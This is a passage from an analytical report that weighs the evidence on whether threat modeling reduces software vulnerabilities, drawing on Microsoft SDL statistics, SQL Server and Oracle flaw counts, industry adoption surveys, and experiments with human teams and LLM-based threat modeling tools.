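| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important bulletins | First 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Bulletins | Not stated | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important vulnerabilities | First year | Not stated | Not stated | 63% |
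| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 15 months each | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 21 months each | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | Security issues | First six months | 36 | 12 | 67% |
| Windows XP Service Pack 2 and Windows Vista | Critical vulnerabilities | First 180 days | Not stated | Not stated | 50% |

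The Windows Server 2003 figures are hard to fit together. The 62 and 24 come from Naraine's article about Lipner and Howard's paper. The paper has a chart of critical and important bulletins in the first year after release. If 62 and 24 are the numbers in that chart, Windows Server 2003 would have had 9 such bulletins in its first 320 days and another 15 in the remaining 45, about twelve times the earlier rate. More likely, 62 and 24 are counts of something else, perhaps individual vulnerabilities, since one bulletin can cover several. That would roughly fit the 63% drop in vulnerabilities that Howard mentioned later that year.

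These drops are large, but a count of serious bulletins can fall for reasons other than better code. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so its staff rated the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards, presumably knowing which product each belonged to. Safer default settings also lower severity, because a flaw in a component that is off by default threatens few customers, even though it is still in the code. Microsoft issued only one bulletin for the web server in Windows Server 2003 in its first two years, and the flaw was in a component of this kind.

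Some of the numbers are also small. If Exchange's eight bulletins had each been equally likely to fall before or after the service pack, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would happen about 7% of the time. The Exchange result alone is therefore weak evidence. The choice of period could also affect the results. Lipner and Howard's charts use 18 months for Exchange and 24 for SQL Server, while Gates used 21 and 15.

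The result for Vista depends on which version of XP it is compared with. Vista had a third as many issues as the original XP in its first six months, but half as many critical vulnerabilities as XP with Service Pack 2, an update that already contained a lot of security work. Softpedia also compares the two systems over the same months, January to July 2007, which avoids comparing researchers' efforts in 2007 with their efforts in 2001. It reports just over 20 vulnerabilities for Vista and close to 40 for XP. But Vista had only about 6% of the market at the time, so researchers had less reason to look for vulnerabilities in it.

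### Four ways to count SQL Server's flaws

Microsoft's count for SQL Server can be checked against an outsider's data. *Which database is more secure?* (Litchfield, 2006) lists the SQL Server flaws that outside researchers reported and Microsoft fixed between December 2000 and November 2006. David Litchfield worked for the security firm NGSSoftware and had found many of the flaws himself.

Service Pack 3 came out in January 2003, so the 15 months before it are roughly October 2001 to December 2002. Recounting Litchfield's list for those months and for the 15 months afterwards gives:

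| Unit | 15 months before | 15 months after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual flaws | 45 | 3 | 93% |
| Entries in the CVE catalog | 19 | 3 | 84% |
| Bulletins for SQL Server itself | 11 | 1 | 91% |
| Bulletins including MDAC | 13 | 3 | 77% |

The units differ because Microsoft often fixed many flaws at once. One bulletin from 2002 covers 15 flaws, and all 15 share a single catalog entry. Litchfield left out the bulletins for MDAC, a set of components for connecting to databases, because MDAC belongs to Windows. Adding them gives exactly Gates's 13 and 3, so Microsoft probably included them. If so, the company used the least flattering of the four counts. There is no sign here that Microsoft chose favorable numbers, though vendors have an obvious reason to do so.

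The timing is a bigger problem. Of the 45 flaws in the earlier period, Microsoft fixed 37 between April and September 2002 and only 3 more from October to December, so the decline began before customers had the service pack. The year 2002 was exceptionally bad, and a product measured just after its worst year will usually appear to improve whatever its maker does.

But this can't explain the whole drop. Even before the bad year, from December 2000 to the end of 2001, Litchfield's list has 13 flaws, or about one a month. From 2003 to November 2006, it has 3 in almost four years. Either SQL Server had become much harder to break or researchers had largely lost interest in it.

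### SQL Server and Oracle

Litchfield's main purpose was to compare SQL Server with Oracle's database, a direct competitor. This supplies something that Microsoft's own figures lack, a similar product from a company outside the program. iTnews' *Microsoft beats Oracle in security showdown* gives the totals as 59 vulnerabilities for SQL Server and 233 for Oracle. Litchfield's detailed lists add up to slightly fewer, 58 and 224, if we leave out a service pack that he counted although it had no published flaw. The totals are less interesting than the years:

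| Period | SQL Server | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 8 | 2 |
| 2001 | 5 | 9 |
| 2002 | 42 | 8 |
| 2003 | 3 | 18 |
| 2004 | 0 | 33 |
| 2005 | 0 | 67 |
| January to November 2006 | 0 | 87 |

Until the end of 2002, SQL Server had 55 reported flaws and Oracle had 19. From 2003 on, SQL Server had 3 and Oracle had 205. A general decline in the search for database flaws would have lowered both counts, so it can't explain SQL Server's drop.

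Litchfield gave most of the credit to the SDL, because the company used what it learned from one flaw to prevent the next. SQL Server 2005 fits this view. It was among the first products to go through the complete SDL, and it had no announced flaws in its first year. Oracle's flagship version had 34 in 2006, according to the same lists.

Researchers may instead have moved from SQL Server to Oracle. Litchfield denied that nobody was looking at SQL Server 2005, saying he knew several good researchers who were. But he also wrote that his own firm was waiting for Oracle to fix another 49 flaws. If one small company can have that many reports pending, a few people's choice of what to study can greatly change the number of flaws reported in a product. Researchers also tend to look where flaws are easy to find, so they could have moved to Oracle because SQL Server had improved.

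Litchfield's firm also had a possible conflict of interest because it had worked for Microsoft on the SDL. In a mailing-list message that OpenNET archived, a critic argued that the firm had an interest in SQL Server looking secure, because flaws would reflect badly on its audits. The critic also asked whether the firm had privately reported flaws in released versions that Microsoft then fixed without a bulletin. Litchfield replied that it had not, and that Microsoft had publicly credited the firm in many bulletins.

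That answers the question about released versions. But the public count excludes flaws that hired testers find before release, while it includes flaws that the same people find in Oracle's finished product. Paying for such testing is a legitimate way to ship fewer vulnerabilities, but it is different from threat modeling, and we can't separate their effects in Litchfield's numbers.

It is also unclear whether Oracle had a similar program. When asked, Litchfield wrote, "Looking at the results, I don't think so." If he inferred from Oracle's flaws that it had no program, the same flaws can't also be used to show what happens to a company without one.

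A test by another outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, deals better with changing attention. Kaminsky ran fuzz tests on several versions of Microsoft Office, and Lipner reports 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010, a drop of 94%. If Kaminsky gave each version the same treatment, the difference can't come from how hard people searched. However, the SDL required Microsoft's teams to run fuzz tests themselves, and a program should do well on a test that its developers have already used to remove flaws. The result is therefore good evidence for fuzz testing but provides almost no evidence about threat modeling.

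### How much credit threat modeling deserves

These comparisons make it likely that Microsoft's program reduced vulnerabilities. They cover several products, and Kaminsky's tests and the contrast with Oracle address some weaknesses in Microsoft's own counts. But they show very little about how much of the reduction came from threat modeling.

To see why, suppose that threat modeling removes a share t of the flaws and that everything else Microsoft did removes a share o of those that are left:

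share of flaws remaining = (1 − t) × (1 − o)

The drop from 62 to 24 is a 61% reduction. If threat modeling did nothing, the other practices account for all of it. If threat modeling removed 10% of the flaws, the other practices must have removed 57% of the rest, and if it removed 30%, they must have removed 45% of the rest. None of these is implausible, and the tables give no basis for choosing among them.

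In the 2004 blog post, Howard named threat modeling as one of 13 kinds of work that were producing results, and added that there was "much more." The other 12 included staff training, penetration tests, and improvements to the compiler and memory handling.

At least 35 of the 58 SQL Server flaws in Litchfield's list were buffer overflows, a kind of memory error. Code review, static analysis and compiler changes address such errors directly, but the data flow diagrams used in threat modeling don't show them. For SQL Server, then, threat modeling probably deserves a small part of the direct credit.

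Threat modeling could still have helped indirectly. Many of the overflows were in built-in procedures that SQL Server's users could call, and with a threat model that marked those procedures as exposed, reviewers would have known where to look first. Lipner and Howard describe guiding code review as one of threat modeling's main uses, along with helping teams choose which file formats and interfaces to fuzz. If a threat model leads a reviewer to a flaw that neither practice would have exposed alone, both were necessary, and dividing the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

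Lipner and Howard rated threat modeling very highly, and the consensus in Microsoft's central security team was that it was the most important component of the SDL. They acknowledged that they had "hard numbers" on bulletins but only "anecdotal data" on the individual components. The team's opinion deserves some weight because it had watched many products go through the process, but its members had also designed and taught that process.

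They also argued that bug counts understate the value of threat modeling, since much of that value comes from stopping people from creating bugs. This is a fair point, but it makes their ranking very hard to refute. The favorable reading of code review in the 2025 Scorecard study has a similar problem. If threat modeling prevents flaws, testers and outsiders should find fewer of them in the finished product, so comparing teams that did and did not threat model could settle the question.

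Microsoft doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. Lipner and Howard wrote that adding the elements of the SDL one at a time had produced gradual improvements, but they gave no figures for each step and had never removed an element to see what would happen. Once the SDL was mandatory, almost every comparable product had a threat model, so there were few products without one to compare with. Microsoft could still have learned something by varying the quality of the threat models, for example by giving expert help to a random half of its teams.

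Lipner and Howard were less consistent about the program as a whole. They called it "premature" to make conclusive claims that the SDL improved security, then wrote a few pages later that experience "demonstrates" its success. The first statement better summarized the evidence they had in 2005. They were clear, though, that a company that created threat models but didn't act on them would get no benefit.

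### Threat modeling inside Microsoft

Before-and-after comparisons work best when the treatment starts on a known date and stays the same, but threat modeling at Microsoft did neither. The company had a documented method from 1999, three years before the security push, so some of the "before" products may have had a little threat modeling. The method also kept changing. In conference slides, Shostack (2008) counted more than one new process a year over almost ten years.

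His paper from the same year gives a less flattering picture of the work in practice than the official accounts do. Shostack thought it reasonable to assume that most people doing threat modeling at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in it in the previous few years. He once met a security team whose members had all become fluent in the jargon by picking it up from colleagues, without ever taking a class.

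The process had also become complicated. The version in Microsoft's book on the SDL had 9 steps, and others had as many as 11. Some steps, such as describing how people would use the product, were easy for any engineer. Others, such as determining the types of threat, were almost certainly too hard for people without security expertise and likely to cause arguments among those who had it.

People added steps to threat modeling because they seemed obviously necessary, often without considering how much work they would take. One example was DREAD, a scoring system for ranking threats by risk. Shostack objected that it added numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgment look like a calculation.

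Many developers saw little connection between threat modeling and their real work. Shostack found that recording each threat as a bug and each mitigation as a feature helped, because developers already had routines for handling both. He also encouraged teams to open security discussions by asking, "can I see your threat model?", which created peer pressure to have a good one.

The wording of the rules also had side effects. The SDL called for threat models of "all new features and the product as a whole." Microsoft often organizes its developers into small groups that each work on one feature, so many teams modeled the features separately and then combined those models to represent the whole product. As Hernan and colleagues had warned, parts that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination.

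Shostack still believed that the methods had been effective at finding flaws in product designs. But when a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he answered that he claimed only that they were useful. He also listed how to measure threat models as an open research problem. If the person in charge of threat modeling at Microsoft did not know how to measure a threat model's quality, the company's vulnerability statistics could hardly show how much good ones had helped.

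This suggests that the early results come from fairly weak threat modeling. Well-trained teams with a simpler method might benefit more from it than Microsoft's did. It is also possible that nearly all of the improvement came from the rest of the SDL.

### How many organizations do it

Microsoft published its methods and encouraged other companies to adopt them. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which began in 2008, is the longest-running study of how far such practices have spread. Assessors interview companies about their software security programs and record which of more than a hundred activities they observe. Black Duck, which sells security testing and BSIMM assessments, owns the study.

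The newest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organizations with about 91,200 applications. In announcing it, Black Duck (2026) highlighted the effects of AI and regulation but gave no figures for threat modeling or design review. The latest detailed numbers are from the previous edition, in Black Duck's datasheet *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) defines the activities.

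| Activity | Firms (of 121) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated code review tools | 106 | 88% |
| Hire outside penetration testers | 104 | 86% |
| Review security features | 99 | 82% |
| Review the design of high-risk applications | 56 | 46% |
| Analyze architecture with a defined process | 37 | 31% |
| Have engineering teams lead that analysis | 20 | 17% |
| Base tests on the results of design reviews | 16 | 13% |
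| Turn the findings into standard design patterns | 8 | 7% |

The closest match to threat modeling is architecture analysis with a defined process, such as Microsoft's method, which Black Duck gives as an example. Reviewing security features is more formulaic. In this study, either 82% or 31% of firms do something like threat modeling, depending on the definition. The lower figure is closer to what this report means by the term, but it misses firms that threat model informally, because Black Duck doesn't count ad hoc approaches. The defined process must also include documenting business risk, which many threat models leave out.

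Even 31% probably overstates how common the practice is in the industry, because firms that join BSIMM already have a security program and want to measure it. The figure is also a share of firms, and a firm may analyze only a few of its applications. Black Duck advises companies to start design reviews with a handful of high-risk products, because a thorough review can't keep up with automated releases.

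The bottom two rows of the table matter for whether threat modeling reduces vulnerabilities. Tests based on a design review can show whether a mitigation works, and standard design patterns let later products benefit from what one team learned. Both practices are rare, even in this group. Firms may achieve the same things in other ways, but the numbers aren't evidence that threat modeling results routinely reach the rest of development.

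A second source is the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), a free framework from OWASP that rates organizations from 0 to 3 on each practice. Its *Benchmark Report* analyzes 30 assessments, mostly of large multinational companies. The average score was 1.44. Design, the category that includes threat modeling, scored 1.5, the second-highest result. Verification, which covers testing and review, scored lowest, at 1.12.

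The design score covers security requirements and secure architecture as well as threat modeling, so it may make threat modeling look stronger than it is. OWASP SAMM's *SAMM Benchmark Updates* describes threat assessment as "historically a low scoring activity." The benchmark report also calls threat modeling underused and attributes this to a lack of support from leaders. Many organizations also write security requirements without systematically checking whether the software meets them, a weakness reflected in the low verification score.

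Thirty assessments are too few for firm conclusions, as OWASP SAMM acknowledges. Its *From Maturity to Mastery* (2026) reports that the collection had grown to 68 entries by November 2025. Unlike BSIMM, SAMM accepts self-assessments, but outside experts conducted over 80% of the original 30.

Surveys that ask practitioners directly give a much more favorable picture. Security Compass, which sells threat modeling software, commissioned *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), a survey of 130 people at organizations with at least 500 developers. Over three quarters called threat modeling a top priority, but only 45% said their company typically did it for every release, and 37% said their company did it only for a product's first release. A third said threat modeling covered more than three quarters of their applications.

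A threat model written for the first release goes out of date as the product changes. If the mug shop had modeled its website before adding the refund agent and never updated the model, it would still count as a company that does threat modeling, but nobody would have considered a malicious email to the agent.

### Whether adoption goes with fewer vulnerabilities

Security Compass also reports that threat modeling reduced risk by an average of 61.4%. This is the only figure in these adoption studies that connects threat modeling to a result, and it is based on every respondent's estimate of how far the practice had reduced critical and high-risk vulnerabilities. Only 41% said that their company used a reduction in high-risk vulnerabilities to judge its threat modeling, so many of the estimates were probably impressions. Even a company that counts carefully can't observe how many vulnerabilities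 it would have had without threat modeling. The similarity to Microsoft's 61% is a coincidence and doesn't make either figure more credible.

BSIMM and SAMM don't measure outcomes. Black Duck describes BSIMM as a record of what organizations are doing, based on interviews and evidence. Its promotional material calls the activities "proven," but its evidence is that many companies do them. This is weak evidence that the activities work, since a company may adopt a security practice to satisfy a customer or regulator. OWASP SAMM is more cautious, and notes that companies generally lack clear measures of the return on their security investments.

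None of these sources shows that organizations that adopt threat modeling have fewer vulnerabilities afterward than those that don't. Industry-wide statistics are unlikely to reveal such a difference. If threat modeling prevented 10% of flaws wherever a company used it, and the 31% of BSIMM firms with a defined process applied it to all their software, the group's total would fall by only about 3% (assuming the firms had similar numbers of flaws to begin with). The doubling of disclosures in 2026 would hide a change of that size.

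Black Duck may be in the best position to find out, because it assesses many of the same firms repeatedly. It could compare the vulnerabilities that outside testers find in a firm's software before and after the firm adopts architecture analysis, using firms that haven't yet adopted it as a control group. Firms often adopt several practices at once, so this would not fully separate the effect of threat modeling from that of the rest of a security program. But comparing each firm with itself would remove the effect of many of the lasting differences between careful and careless companies that complicated the Scorecard studies.

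## How many real threats people and tools find

Company statistics mix the effects of threat modeling with those of the rest of a security program, but experiments can isolate one step, finding threats. Researchers give people or tools a description of a system, then collect and grade the threats they list. This measures how many threats a team notices (roughly *r* in the earlier formula), not whether the software gets safer.

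### Students with a checklist

Scandariato and colleagues ran their experiment over three years of a university course. The 57 participants, master's students in computer science, worked in teams of three to five on a newspaper publisher's system for producing and selling digital editions. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. The students had more training than most people doing threat modeling at Microsoft, and the project counted heavily toward their grades.

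In the first two years, ten teams analyzed a version of the system with no security controls. On average, 81% of the threats they listed were valid (precision), but they found only 36% of the threats they should have found (recall). They found 1.8 valid threats per person-hour, or 0.9 including the time they spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analyzed a version with logins and access rules. Precision was 76%, recall was 31%, and the rate fell to 0.5, perhaps because these teams' diagrams had over three times as many elements.

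One team found 53 of 55 threats, which pulled the average up to 36%. The other nine teams averaged 29%, and the median team found about a quarter. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more valid threats. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues concluded from the questionnaires and conversations at the exams that the students didn't realize how much they had missed. Teams that rated the threat-finding step as harder tended to find more threats.

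The students missed all this even though they worked from a published catalog of threats. The researchers counted a threat as overlooked if it was in the catalog, applied to the system and was missing from the team's report, so the low recall wasn't due to a lack of imagination or of knowledge about attackers. The length of the catalog seems to have overwhelmed the students. For example, it has 20 entries for denial of service, and the teams overlooked almost three times as many threats of that type as they found. Software can go through a long list without getting tired, which is a good reason to expect tools to help.

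### Two versions of STRIDE

A better procedure might also help, although an earlier experiment with 110 students found no significant difference between two versions of STRIDE in precision or in valid threats per hour. In one version, the team considers each element of the diagram separately, and in the other, each interaction between two elements. The interaction version uses a longer reference table, and its documentation treats it as more suitable for experts.

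In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students. Nearly all worked in pairs, and they had about two hours to analyze a home monitoring system. Precision was 40% for the standard version and 43% for the variant, again not a significant difference. The variant came out slightly ahead on both measures, reversing the order in the original experiment.

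With 22 teams whose precision ranged from 0% to 87%, the experiment was too small to show whether the two versions work equally well. Mbaka and Tuma tested whether the results were close enough to count as equivalent (within 5 percentage points for precision), and the data didn't support that. The original study found a significant difference in recall, but the replication didn't measure recall, so we don't know whether that result would hold up.

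Precision was about half of what Scandariato and colleagues had found, partly because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as false if the students had left out its description or their assumptions, even when its type and its place in the diagram were right. One pair handed in 70 threats, of which only 7 counted as valid, and someone in a company would have to read all 70 to find them.

### Professionals and serious threats

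Results from students may not predict what professionals would find. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed four small teams at two automotive companies. One was a multinational truck maker, where most participants had security training. The other was a smaller firm working on autonomous driving, where participants knew their system well but had little security background.

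At each company, one team used STRIDE and the other used eSTRIDE, a version that considers risk first. An eSTRIDE team first marks the most important assets and what could harm them, then follows only those assets through the diagram. The truck maker's system lets drivers update a truck's control software from a phone. Preventing tampering with that software matters much more than keeping it secret, so the eSTRIDE team could skip most disclosure threats.

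The two methods produced valid threats at about the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams found more of the serious ones:

| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Autonomous driving, STRIDE | Autonomous driving, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Threats marked false | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

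The result is promising because the difference was in the same direction at both companies. But each company had only one team per method, so one unusually good analyst could explain the difference. Some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and they decided which threats were valid and which were high-priority, consulting the companies about unclear cases.

The number of valid threats can also be misleading. The less experienced company found about twice as many per hour as the truck maker, largely because its teams rarely stopped to discuss whether an attack was feasible. Only 29% of its valid threats were high-priority, compared with 48% at the truck maker. The researchers also agreed with only 32% of the priorities its STRIDE team assigned, compared with 73% for the truck maker's STRIDE team. A company that works from the top of such a list will spend much of its effort on less important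 threats.

Precision depended on how much the team wrote down here too. Of the 15 threats marked false for the truck maker's STRIDE team, 13 were marked that way because the team hadn't documented them well enough to judge. The team's precision was 44% as marked, but would be 86% without those 13 threats and 93% if all 13 were valid.

The rates in these experiments look very different, partly because some count a whole team's hour as one hour. Dividing by the number of people gives a more consistent picture:

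| Experiment | Participants | Method | Valid threats per person-hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students | STRIDE | 1.8 | 81% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students | STRIDE | 0.5 | 76% |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | Standard / variant | 1.3 / 1.8 | 40% / 43% |
| Tuma and colleagues, truck maker | 7 professionals | STRIDE / eSTRIDE | 1.0 / 0.6 | 44% / 100% |
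| Tuma and colleagues, autonomous driving | 6 professionals | STRIDE / eSTRIDE | 1.9 / 1.9 | 77% / 70% |

In all of these studies, finding a valid threat took between half an hour and two hours of somebody's time. That is little time to spend on a threat that would have become a serious flaw, but a lot to spend on one of dozens that nobody will act on.

### Judging threats that others have listed

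Someone also has to decide which of the listed threats are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment on this step and published the plan before collecting their main data. They first ran a pilot with 41 students. Each student judged 10 real and 10 made-up threats to two common software systems. Some students had a data flow diagram, some could consult a language model (GPT-3.5), some had both and some had neither.

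| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgments (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the model accepted more real threats and also more bogus ones. Those with both kinds of help barely beat the 10 right answers expected from a coin toss. The groups had only about ten students each, so their exact ranking means little. Every student with the model accepted its first answer, which is more informative than the ranking. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably give better advice, but people who accept the first answer will also accept its mistakes.

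The main experiment was to use professionals, and its results don't appear to be out yet. A separate experiment by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, had 98 students in two countries judge real and fabricated threats. Adding a data flow diagram to a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, did not significantly improve their judgments, though the students considered the data flow diagrams useful. The diagrams may still help people find threats in the first place, which this experiment didn't test.

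### The problem of the answer key

To calculate recall, researchers need a complete list of the real threats, and nobody has one. They usually ask experts to write a list and treat it as the answer key. If the experts overlook a threat, a team that finds it may even lose marks.

Suppose the mug shop's system faces 50 real threats and an expert lists 30 of them. A tool lists 24 threats, all real, and 18 of them are on the expert's list. Its measured recall is 18/30, or 60%, but it found only 24/50, or 48%, of the real threats. Its measured precision is 18/24, or 75%, but its true precision is 100%. Scoring the tool against an incomplete list here overstates its recall and understates its precision.

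Scandariato and colleagues based their answer key on the same threat catalog that the students used. Two experts decided which entries applied to the system. In the first two years, they marked the students' reports separately and disagreed on less than 4% of the threats. The marking was therefore consistent, but both experts were checking against the same catalog, so a real threat that wasn't in it would have counted as an error.

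Some tests of AI tools use a more circular answer key. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) describes an AI system for banks. Its developers built their answer key of 50 examples with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and then checked it by hand. A perfect score on such a test mainly shows that the AI can reproduce an existing tool's output. If Microsoft's tool misses a kind of threat and the people checking the key don't notice, an AI tool that finds the threat gets no credit.

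*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, checked its list of threats against the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that generates threats with a language model. The researchers ran the tool once on each of five versions of the system, and all 124 threats it produced matched something on their list. This is mildly reassuring, but the list could still be incomplete, because both could have missed the same threats. The researchers had also given STRIDE-GPT their own definitions, which they acknowledge may have increased the agreement, and another language model did the matching.

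Comparing two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of recall without any key. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and checking how many of them turn up in the next. If a second team finds half of the threats that the first team found, it has probably found about half of all the threats. The estimated total is:

total = (threats found by team 1 × threats found by team 2) / threats found by both

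At the truck maker, the teams found 12 and 13 valid threats, with 6 in common, so the estimated total is 12 × 13 / 6 = 26. At the other company, the teams found 40 and 32, with 14 in common, so the estimated total is 40 × 32 / 14, or about 91. By these estimates, each team's recall was between 35% and 50%, close to the students' average.

The estimate assumes that the teams' chances of finding a threat are independent. If some threats are obvious to everyone, the real total is higher than estimated and recall is lower. But STRIDE and eSTRIDE lead teams to look for different threats, which pushes the real total down and recall up. Whatever the real total, no team's recall could have been above 69%, because each team missed valid threats that the other team at its company found.

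### Scoring tools against known flaws

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tried a different kind of key. Programmers have written deliberately insecure applications so that people can practice attacking them, and these come with a list of their flaws. Adamov and colleagues gave two threat modeling tools the architecture, data flow diagram and description of two such applications, without the list. An expert then checked how many of the known flaws the tools' threats covered:

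coverage = known vulnerabilities that at least one threat describes / all known vulnerabilities

The two applications were AzureGoat, a cloud service with 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, an imitation bank with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support. The tools were Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies a fixed library of threats to a diagram, and ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, which used the language model GPT-5 and several public threat lists.

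| Tool and input | AzureGoat | VulnBank | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 | 39 of 70 | 56% |
| ThreMoLIA, least documentation | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 | 53 of 70 | 76% |
| ThreMoLIA, best configurations | 7 of 7 | 58 of 63 | 65 of 70 | 93% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with Microsoft's tool. For the bottom row, the researchers gave ThreMoLIA extra project documents about VulnBank and merged the results of two configurations, which covered 54 and 52 flaws on their own. They also ran each configuration three times and combined the results, without explaining how, but ran Microsoft's tool once. If they counted a flaw as covered whenever any run mentioned it, ThreMoLIA had three chances to find each flaw even in the middle row.

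Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI customer support, and ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all of them. A tool with a fixed library can't identify a kind of attack that the library doesn't contain. If the mug shop had used Microsoft's tool after adding its refund agent, the tool probably wouldn't have listed malicious emails either. But ThreMoLIA's best result covered 26 more flaws than Microsoft's, and the AI flaws account for only 10 of that difference. Of the other 60 flaws, Microsoft's tool covered 39 (65%) and ThreMoLIA covered 55 (92%).

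The two configurations also test the fish-counting method. They covered 54 and 52 of VulnBank's flaws, and the merged result was 58, so they must have had 48 in common. The method would therefore estimate a total of 54 × 52 / 48, or about 58.5, but the application has at least 63 known flaws. The estimate is too low because the two configurations tended to miss the same flaws. Running a similar tool again finds a few more threats, but agreement between the runs is weak evidence that few remain.

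The study's largest gap is that its coverage score has no penalty for false alarms. A tool that listed every threat in every textbook would score 100%. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, since a system can have any number of valid threats. That is true, but someone still has to read every threat the tool lists. Adamov and colleagues plan to report precision separately. ThreMoLIA also uses a language model to remove invented threats, so its precision depends on how well that check works.

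The results also call for caution because the researchers tested their own tool, especially since deciding whether a broadly worded threat "describes" a particular flaw takes judgment. GPT-5's training data may also have included the two applications. The researchers renamed both to make them harder to recognize, but a model might still recognize the design. Practice applications are made for teaching, so they probably contain more textbook flaws than ordinary software does. Two practice applications are also too few to show how well ThreMoLIA would work on a company's own system.

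### Other tests of AI tools

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with threat lists written by human novices and experts, for two applications that identify people by biometric data such as their faces. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but their relative performance was low, and they were worst at finding the threats that experts had listed.

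Differences in the answer keys may explain much of the disagreement. Adamov and colleagues tested whether a tool lists flaws that are mostly well known, while Mollaeefar and colleagues tested whether it lists the threats an expert would. A tool could easily do well on the first test and badly on the second. The benchmark also used software to match threats by the similarity of their wording, which may have missed some matches that a person would accept. The models differed too, and a tool's results in the benchmark depended about as much on the model's reasoning ability as on how the tool's developers had written the prompts. Newer models should therefore do better, but we don't know how much better they would do on expert-level threats.

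*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on a simpler task, sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the six STRIDE types. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modeling. This result deserves less weight than those of the other two studies, because a team can still fix a threat that it has put in the wrong category.

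Most evaluations also don't measure whether the output is useful, so a generic warning can count fully toward recall even if it tells the team nothing new. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues give examples from a face recognition system in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. One AI tool produced a useful warning that an attacker could unlock a user's device with a good photograph of the user. But STRIDE-GPT listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a mitigation. Verreydt and colleagues propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and be specific to the system.

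The output may also change from one attempt to the next. Shostack warns on the Shostack + Friends blog that small changes in wording can greatly alter a language model's answer, even when they mean nothing to a person. Two engineers who describe the mug shop slightly differently could get different threats, so a company would need to test its tool repeatedly on its own kind of system.

### Recall and the flaws that ship

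Even a tool with 93% coverage might prevent few vulnerabilities. The tools in Adamov and colleagues' study had no access to the applications' code, so they would list much the same threats for a carefully programmed version of VulnBank with the same diagram and description. They predicted problems that are common in such systems, and someone would still have to check whether a particular application had them.

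Many of the planted flaws are also the kind that a scanner or penetration test might catch before release, so they wouldn't count toward *N* in the earlier formula.

A longer list can make things worse. Suppose the mug shop's team has time to investigate 40 threats. One tool lists 50 threats, 20 of which correspond to flaws the team would otherwise ship, and another lists 400, 35 of which do. If the team picks threats at random, it will find on average 16 flaws with the shorter list (40/50 × 20) but only 3 or 4 with the longer one (40/400 × 35), although the second tool has much higher recall. If the longer list were perfectly ranked, the team would find all 35. The second tool's value therefore depends on how well someone can rank its output, and the inexperienced automotive team got most of its priorities wrong.

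None of these experiments followed a system through to release, but Scandariato and colleagues did look past the threat list to the security requirements. In the third year, the students wrote these requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team neglected authentication, although the assignment explicitly asked for it. They assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted connections for sending them, and sessions that expire. They also added backup defenses in case an access rule failed.

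These changes could prevent real vulnerabilities. But there were only four teams, and no comparison group that simply spent the same time thinking about security again, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. No one built the system to see whether it was harder to attack.

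## What happened when an organization started threat modeling

The student experiments ended with lists of threats and requirements, but *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, followed a real organization for months afterward to see what it did with its list. In 2017 the researchers taught threat modeling to staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the computer systems of a city government with 143 departments, agencies and offices and more than 300,000 employees. The organization had relied mainly on vendors' security products and on following city and industry rules, and none of the participants had applied a threat modeling method before. Microsoft changed many security practices at once, but the researchers in New York introduced only threat modeling, so its effects should be easier to isolate.

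### The Center of Gravity method

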